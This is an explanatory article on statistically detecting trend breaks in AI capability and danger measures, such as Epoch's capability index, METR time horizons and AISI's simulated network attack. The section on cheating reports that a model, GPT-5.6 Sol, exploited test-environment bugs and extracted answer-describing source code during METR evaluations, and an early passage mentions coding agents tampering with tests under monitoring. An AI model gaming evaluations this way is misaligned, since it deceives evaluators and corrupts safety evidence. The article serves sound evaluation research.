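# Detecting Trend Breaks in AI Capabilities and Dangers from a Few Frontier Model Generations

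## Why frontier trends rest on so few data points

A trend break in artificial intelligence is a lasting departure of some measured quantity, such as the best available model's test score, from its previous path. Researchers look for such breaks in measures of what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. They study frontier models, the most capable of their time, which a few companies (chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) now release every few weeks or months. Major steps, such as the one from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5, come far less often, so researchers have very few data points for judging whether a trend has broken.

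Trend breaks matter for safety because developers make models safe largely by trial and correction. A developer tests a model, finds that it does something it should not, changes the training or adds a safeguard, and applies the lesson to the next model. This works only as long as one generation's failures help predict the next's. Suppose a company's monitor flags 95 in 100 cases where a coding agent tampers with the tests instead of repairing the program, and the company measured that rate on a model that could manage about an hour's work. The rate is probably still a fair guide if the next model manages an hour and a half, but the company has no good reason to expect the same rate if the next model manages a week's work, since the tampering may now take forms that the older model could not produce. A break therefore makes the company's existing safety evidence less useful. Epoch AI, a research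 organisation that tracks AI progress, also suggests watching for breaks because an acceleration in capability scores could serve as an early warning if AI systems came to automate AI research.

However, danger can rise sharply even when capability improves smoothly. A model that improves by the usual amount may become able to complete a cyberattack unaided, or to tell a test from real use. A break in the capability trend also does not necessarily create new danger.

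### Level jumps and slope changes

A trend break can be either a level jump, which is a one-off rise after which progress continues at the old rate, or a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The invented scores below are for one new model a year. The old trend is 10 points a year, and something unusual happens in year 3.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
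|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Level jump: score | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 165 |
| Level jump: gap to old trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slope change: score | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 170 | 195 |
| Slope change: gap to old trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| No break, one high score: score | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 140 | 150 |
| No break, one high score: gap to old trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

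All of these series stand at 145 in year 3, so no statistical method can distinguish them from the scores alone until later models are released. If the gap closes again, there was one unusual model and no trend break. The definition requires a lasting departure to exclude such cases. If the gap stays at 15, progress stays a year and a half ahead of the old schedule. If the gap grows, progress is four and a half years ahead by year 5, and the lead is still increasing.

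### How the two main series work

Most of the argument about breaks turns on two measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and it separates models only for a short time: weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all near 100%. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach that ceiling within one to three years. The index gets round this by joining many benchmarks together with one formula:

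score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The score is the share of the available marks that a model earns on a benchmark, between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability number, which becomes the ECI. Each benchmark has one number for difficulty and one for slope. Difficulty is the capability at which a model would earn half the marks. The slope sets how fast scores rise as capability passes that point, and it is low for a benchmark whose problems range from easy to very hard. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and zero into one half.

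Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88%, one at 160 scores 98%, and one at 170 scores 99.8%. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points to the score, and the last adds fewer than two. On a chart of this benchmark alone, progress would appear to slow to a stop, even though capability rose by the same amount each time.

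A fitting procedure estimates capability, difficulty and slope together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Models with results on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, at its medium setting, scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The index can use such overlaps to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

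The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rate of ten points a year means nothing alone, but a change from five to ten means that progress has doubled in speed. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon described below. Because all the scores are estimated together, new data can change old scores and therefore which models count as record models, meaning those that scored higher at release than every earlier model. In a table that Epoch AI published with data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.29 and the later Claude Fable 5 at 161.00, so Fable 5 set no record. By September, Epoch AI's table had them at 161.71 and 162.48, which made Fable 5 a record model. Describing a model with one number is a deeper simplification, as Epoch AI concedes.

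The other measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model is estimated to complete half the time. It comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which run from choices that take a second to projects of around thirty hours. They timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks, gave each task to each model about eight times, and marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they then fitted a curve:

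probability of success = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of task length lowers the bracket by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two values determine its curve, which puts the probability of success at roughly one third on two-hour tasks and one tenth on eight-hour tasks.

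The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives a doubling time of 212 days over 2019 to 2025.

Both measures use the same S-curve, but the ECI estimates difficulty from which models succeed, whereas METR bases it on how long humans take. A horizon therefore has a natural unit, time, and an ECI score has none.

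### Counting the observations

These series contain 24 points on a generous count and 19 on a strict one. The September table from Epoch AI runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and marks 23 models as leading. They form two overlapping lines, one of 13 reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one of ten other models. Five of those ten beat only earlier models of their own kind and trailed a reasoning model already on the market, so 18 models led outright when they came out. Both counts also include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a software vendor's post, reports that it set a further record.

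These points bunch together in time. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days and that the typical leader since then has lasted about seven weeks, so the first year of the period contributes only one record. Any increase in the estimated score, however small, also counts as a new leader. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.29 points, well inside the margin of error.

The horizon series is also sparse. Kwa and colleagues had 13 models covering six years, and when they first fitted a trend to models from 2023 onwards, only two of those models dated from 2023, both versions of GPT-4.

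By contrast, OpenAI had only three numbered generations in the same period: GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three points are too few to show how unevenly capabilities improved between generations. In the September table, GPT-5 scores 23.8 points above GPT-4 after 29 months, an average of about 10 points a year, but the best model of June 2024, fifteen months in, had gained less than four of those points. Version numbers are also a naming choice. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about two months older.

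The longer list of record models does not fully solve this problem, because many of them are variants of one another. A developer first trains a large base model on text, which is the expensive part, and can then derive several products from it by training it further or letting it compute for longer on each question. Products with a common base share its training data and many of its strengths and gaps. Outsiders seldom know which products share a base, but the names are a rough guide. Grouped by name, the 18 record models fall into nine families, with six of the models in the GPT-5 family.

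Testing six variants of one base model gives little more information about the trend than testing a single model, equivalent to about 1.2 independent models in the following example. Suppose that a model's score departs from the trend for two reasons: luck with the base model, which all its variants inherit, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck with the particular variant, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single model's score then typically departs from the trend by about 2.2 points. The average of six unrelated models would typically depart by only 0.9 points, because their luck largely cancels. The average of six variants of one base would still depart by about 2.0 points, because averaging reduces only the luck they don't share.

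Comparing variants of the same base model cancels out what they inherited from it, so the GPT-5 family does show how far a developer can improve a product line in nine months, but not whether the next base model will fall on the same trend line. Variants also appear close together in time, and six of the seven records between August 2025 and April 2026 carry the GPT-5 name. If that base happened to turn out well, a run of consecutive points would lie above the old trend and look like a level jump.

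METR's data points are also dependent because all models in the series face the same tasks, but this dependence does less harm. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's time horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon.

### What an analyst must choose before testing

With so few points, decisions that would hardly matter in a long series can determine the result, and the clearest example is the choice of models. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the reasoning models and another to the rest, and finds gains of 14 and 6 points a year respectively. It starts the slower line with GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the data. But GPT-4 precedes the next model on that line by almost a year, so it strongly affects the slope. The line rises by 6.4 points a year with all ten models, but a least-squares fit to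 the other nine gives 10.8, which removes more than half of the contrast with the reasoning models. A large part of the contrast therefore depends on GPT-4, though this doesn't show that it should be excluded, since leaving it out also removes the slow year in which no model overtook it. The horizon series is just as sensitive to the choice of models. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months using all their models and about three months using only those from 2024, and they warned against extrapolating from so narrow a range.

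The measured trend also depends on the benchmark. For the 2024 models, the doubling time was 104 days on METR's own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified's easiest tasks are too short, which would understate the horizons of the weaker, mostly earlier models and make the trend too steep.

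Plotting models by date requires choosing which date to use. Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. With the release date, o3's predecessor o1 led for 98 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. With the publication date, o3 would have ended that lead after three days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have set a record. An analyst may also plot models against the computing power used to train them instead of the date, or plot a danger against a capability index.

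Finally, the analyst must assume a form for the trend. A straight line in ECI points and a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon are different assumptions about what "no break" would look like, and the form of the break is a further assumption. Epoch AI notes that its method for detecting accelerations assumed a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual. More flexible forms use up more data. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its level and its slope, while a line that may change both at an unknown break date has five. With Astra included, the 19 records leave 14 observations to spare after such a fit, and the ten families leave five. Three generations are too few to determine five numbers, and a line that bends at GPT-5 will pass exactly through all three points whatever the scores are.

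## What error is contained in a single data point

A line fitted through the scores of record-setting models treats each score as exact, although each is an estimate. The horizon series best shows how large the errors are, because METR publishes a 95% interval with each value. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR reports that these intervals usually extend by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for the newest models.

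The first three rows below come from Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the measure that METR released the same month. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and the rest come from METR's evaluations of the last two models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
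| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating scored as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 |

### Few tasks and few runs

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model makes six independent attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This gives well over a thousand attempts per model, but attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. In the evaluation where METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

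Repeating the tasks that GPT-5 always solves or always fails would add almost no information. Suppose a suite contains 14 randomly chosen tasks of this length, and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on those it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With six attempts per task, the measured success rate has a standard error of 11.4 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same 14 tasks would lower that only to 10.9, whereas 28 tasks with six attempts each would lower it to 8.0. Fourteen is a realistic number. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite, and the best models' horizons moved through that range in 2025.

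METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by building new data sets from the existing one. The procedure draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. METR fits the success curve to the new data set and calculates the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. Resampling only the attempts would ignore the error that comes from the choice of tasks, and the interval would be far too narrow.

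Most of the width comes from the choice of tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the 34 tasks whose text is public, and the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored between 0% and 50%, and Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

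The bootstrap covers only this kind of chance variation. It assumes that the human times, the shape of the curve and the scoring of each attempt are correct, but each adds further error.

### Estimated human times

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of professionals' times on successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task and note that METR uses an expert's guess instead for 29% of tasks. These guesses are much more common among the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

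These times are rough. By METR's analysis, four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The errors roughly cancel over most of the range, but not at the top. Suppose a suite has many tasks that really take eight hours and hardly any that take 32. Errors will make some eight-hour tasks look like 16-hour tasks, with few underestimated 32-hour tasks to balance them. A model that passes the "16-hour" tasks may only have passed tasks that really take eight hours.

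To gauge the size of this bias, METR added extra random noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, to between seven and nine hours. METR stresses that the method is very uncertain, and a simpler check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. The noise made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so it mainly inflates the end of the series, where it could be mistaken for an acceleration.

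Another choice lowers the measured horizons instead. METR ignores failed human attempts when it sets task lengths, mostly because people often failed for unrelated reasons. But an attempt abandoned after five hours is still some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

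### The fitted curve

METR's S-shaped curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet even strong models occasionally fail easy ones. The fitting procedure maximises the logarithm of the probability of the observed results, and a failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance lowers that logarithm three times as much as one that it gave a 10% chance. Unexpected failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which moves a strong model's 50% point towards longer tasks.

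Better performance can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the real results, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the alternatives gave a lower horizon than the standard method. A version in which all models share one steepness best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

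Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relation from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the frontier moved through much of this two-to-30-minute range in 2024, from about five minutes for GPT-4o in May to about 40 for o1 in December, so some of the fast growth measured that year may have required only modest improvements in the models.

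### The ceiling of the task suite

METR needs tasks on both sides of a model's horizon to locate it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to the model solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper bound. METR's David Rein wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

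Claude Mythos Preview came even closer to the ceiling. METR reported its horizon only as "at least 16 hours", and just five of the 228 tasks are that long. One more success or failure among those five changes the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval, 55 hours, comes from extending the curve beyond the longest task. METR now warns on its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

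Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in a progress report covering February 2026, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. A real break can then go unseen, because models with horizons of 30 and 100 hours would both solve almost every task. A lack of hard tasks can also exaggerate a gain, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

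### Cheating by the model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different horizons from one set of attempts. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same standard set-up. For example, it put exploits into interim submissions to learn about one task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

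METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Scoring it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and leaves no data on several informative long tasks. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024.

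A dishonest attempt does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. The lowest figure is therefore probably too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks, and the highest is too high if it could not have solved them all. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, an analyst cannot cite it as evidence that the trend continued.

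### Errors that models share

If an easy task suite inflates every model's horizon by half, the trend does not change. Horizons of one hour and four hours become 90 minutes and six hours, which are still two doublings apart. But METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so each interval includes all the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, even the part that scales every horizon equally.

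Suppose the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings and the model-specific part has a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is 0.5 doublings, which gives a 95% interval of about a factor of two in each direction, similar to METR's. When two models are compared, the shared part cancels, and the ratio of their horizons is uncertain by a factor of 1.8. An analyst who treated the two published intervals as independent would get a factor of 2.6.

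Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor test of whether two models differ. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another online critique, objects that the intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although the later model was obviously more capable. The overlap partly reflects luck that both models shared. The critique's claim that the series cannot reveal trends over short periods is stronger. With a doubling time of 89 days, horizons take more than ten weeks to grow by a factor of 1.8, and developers often release successive record models closer together than that.

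Errors in human times affect the trend only if they vary with task length. A uniform error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but leave the trend unchanged. METR found that random noise in the times hardly changed the long-run slope, and ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. METR adds that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so an error that doubled the apparent length of the longest tasks would add only one more.

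The same error matters far more in a short series. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the tasks labelled eight hours really take four, there were only two doublings, of six months each. METR's January note credits Tom Cunningham with the point that most of the long tasks lack human times, so a systematic error in their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The error could also hide an acceleration. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose speed would make those tasks look too short, and that METR lacked the data to test this.

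### How re-measurement moves a trend

Time Horizon 1.1 directly tests how stable the points are, because it measures the same models again. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and moved its tests to different software. The new horizons differed from the old ones as follows.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
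| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, although the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell just below its old lower bound of 4.0 minutes. Estimates for early models went down and those for late models went up, so the trend became steeper, whereas an error that shifted every model by the same factor would have left the slope unchanged. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, 29 months apart, the old values imply 4.7 doublings and the new ones 5.9, which shortens the doubling time from 6.2 months to 4.9.

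When METR re-measured models with added tasks and new software, its estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Part of the difference may come from the selection of models, since METR re-measured only 14 of 33. The new software contributed little. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had no new measurements of the three earliest models and kept their old values.

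About a month later, on 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on steep curves. The penalty had lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days. The 89-day estimate predates the correction and is probably a few days too short.

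Mixing values from the old and new suites can also produce a jump. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times that of o3 on the old suite and 1.8 times on the new one, but dividing GPT-5's new value by o3's old one gives a ratio of 2.3.

This risk has returned with METR's latest estimates. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and it shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. Longer tasks should raise the suite's ceiling, but the time people need for them is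 the hardest to establish, and horizons from the new suite cannot simply extend the old trend line.

### Why record models look better than they are

A model can set a record because it is better or because measurement error happened to raise its score. Record scores are therefore too high on average, even if the errors average zero across all models. This bias grows with the number of models competing for the record.

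For two equally good models, the bias is the average of the larger of their two errors. Let X and Y be these errors, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger is (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2. The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2, so its absolute value averages √2 × √(2/π) = 1.13, and half of that is 0.56. For more than two models, the average comes from numerical calculation. The last column below gives the bias in ECI points, assuming each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

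| Equally good models | Average of the largest standard normal error | Average bias in the record (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |

If the record is the best score among ten equally good models instead of two, it is about 1.5 points higher without any progress. If the number of models grows from two to ten over one year and then stays there, the trend looks 1.5 points a year too steep during that year, and the record remains 1.5 points too high afterwards. This error is a quarter of the slower rate that Epoch AI found, 6 points a year, but far too small to explain the increase from 6 to 14 points a year.

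The calculation assumes that the models are equally good and their errors independent, which makes it close to a worst case. Clearly weaker models rarely win by luck, and errors shared by all the models raise every score without affecting which one wins. If half of the error variance is shared, going from two models to ten adds about 1.0 point instead of 1.5.

The record horizon depends on how many models an organisation tests, which can differ from how many developers release. METR cautions that its results do not cover all the most capable models, and its tracking page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. With the model-specific error of 0.3 doublings assumed earlier, testing ten equally good models instead of two would raise the record horizon by about 22%. In its January note, METR likewise says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above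 the previous best.

A lucky record also affects which later models enter the series, because they must beat its inflated score. A slightly better model with ordinary luck may never qualify, so steady progress can look like a jump followed by a pause.

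## How the choice of danger measure can create or hide a break

Even if every model's score were exact, the shape of the trend would depend on the scale. METR's later estimates put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours, slightly below the earlier 5.3, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. That increase of 7.1 hours is larger than all earlier gains in time horizon combined. But it is 1.3 doublings, and the horizon had already doubled more than six times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. A plot of hours therefore shows a dramatic break in early 2026, while a plot of the logarithm of hours shows a step slightly larger than usual.

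### Whether capability has a natural unit

Some critics argue that neither plot is right, because capability has no natural unit. We can ask whether a room is warming faster than before because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. But test scores can show only that model C beats model B and that B beats model A, not how the two gaps compare in size, which a claim of acceleration requires.

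The Epoch Capabilities Index appears to solve this, but its formula has an equivalent form with a different scale. Let S be e^capability and K be e^difficulty. Then

sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty)) = S^slope / (S^slope + K^slope)

Both sides predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result can favour one over the other. But if capability rises by the same number of points each year, S is multiplied by the same factor each year, so its curve keeps getting steeper.

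The index also assumes that all benchmarks have S-shaped curves that differ only in position and slope. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and an analyst could straighten any rising series. For example, the earlier invented scores with a level jump were 100, 110, 120, 145, 155, 165. If the stretch from 120 to 145 counts as 10 points instead of 25, the series becomes 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150, with no jump.

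Such a rescaling needs a reason why the scale should be stretched exactly where the jump occurred. It also implies that any group of models crossing the same range of scores should appear to speed up there, whatever the date. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a possible test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found them four to seven months behind the closed frontier in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If both groups speed up at the same score but months apart, a distorted scale becomes more plausible. The test is imperfect because developers of open models may copy the leaders' methods with a similar delay.

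A distortion of this kind may have affected both main series in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new mathematics and coding benchmarks, which suit them well. If those benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones did, and the index doesn't fully account for this, steady progress would look faster. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and the frontier moved from the short tasks towards the long ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark that Epoch AI also checked, shows no acceleration. Two series with a common flaw don't independently confirm each other. That they share one is still a conjecture, but it weakens the argument that two different measures cannot both be wrong.

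The best reply to the critics is that a scale doesn't need a natural unit if it predicts well. The logarithm of the time horizon followed a roughly straight line for six years, which the definition of the measure did not guarantee. A departure from that line is therefore informative whether or not a doubling always represents the same gain in "true" capability. A rescaling invented after the jump has no comparable record of predicting later results.

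Another way to justify a scale is by the harm it tracks. Completed attacks, stolen money and hours of expert work an attacker no longer needs can all be measured in ordinary units. But the scale that best tracks harm may be poor for forecasting.

### Steady reliability and sudden success

Suppose that a harmful task has 200 steps and that a mistake at any step makes the whole task fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, the model completes the task with probability r^200. It completes a task of n steps half the time when r^n = 1/2, or n = ln(1/2) / ln(r). In the following example, each generation halves the failure rate per step.

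| Generation | Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 6.6 | under one in a billion |
| 2 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.0035% |
| 3 | 0.975 | 27.4 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.9875 | 55.1 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.99375 | 110.6 | 29% |

The same five models can support claims of acceleration, steady progress or deceleration, depending on the measure. The task length they complete half the time roughly doubles with each generation, so its logarithm follows an almost straight line. Success on the full task stays near zero for three generations and then rises sharply, which looks like a sudden acceleration. Reliability per step gains 5 percentage points, then 2.5, then 1.25, then about 0.6, which looks like a slowdown. Growth in the full-task success rate also appears to slow on a logarithmic scale, since the rate grows by a factor of about 50,000, then 180,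 13 and 3.5.

If the failure rate per step kept halving, the next three generations would succeed 53%, 73% and 86% of the time. The success curve would flatten, as any score does near its maximum.

If harm occurs only when all 200 steps succeed, the success curve is the right measure of danger. Between generations 3 and 5, an attacker goes from one success in about 160 attempts to more than one in four. This increase in danger is real, even though no trend in reliability broke. But a developer who tracked only completed tasks would have had almost no warning before generation 4. The task length that a model completes half the time is a better basis for a forecast, and the developer can then convert the forecast length into a probability of success.

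The conversion depends on how attackers would use the model. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.35% in generation 2, 47% in generation 3 and over 99.9% in generation 4, so the danger appears earlier than it does when measured by the success rate of a single attempt. It also appears earlier, and less abruptly, if the attacker can do damage after only 60 steps. The chance of completing 60 steps is 5% in generation 2, 22% in generation 3, 47% in generation 4 and 69% in generation 5.

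### A simulated attack scored by steps and by completions

A real example is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which finished the attack. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

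In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. With up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The completion rate thus jumped to 30% after eighteen months at zero, while the average number of steps, which had long been rising, increased by 38% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

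Ten attempts per model are too few to establish the jump in completions. A model with no successes in ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and if two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as 0 against 3 would arise about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.21). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The gap between 0 and 6 is much harder to attribute to luck (p = 0.01). AISI was still unsure whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

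The average number of steps completed is less sensitive to luck on the last few steps, but it counts all steps equally. If every step were equally hard, an average of 16 would imply about a 95.3% chance of completing each step and a 22% chance of finishing all 32. Opus 4.6 would then fail ten times in a row only 9% of the time, so a few especially hard steps may have stopped it. The steps also appear unequal in AISI's estimates of how long they would take a human expert. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps made up only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of work (43%). AISI cautions that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

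A larger token budget can change the result as much as a new model does. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased Opus 4.6's average from 9.8 steps to 16, and switching to Mythos Preview added about six more. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a generous budget can make the gap between generations look wider. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the series comparable but understates what the newest models can do.

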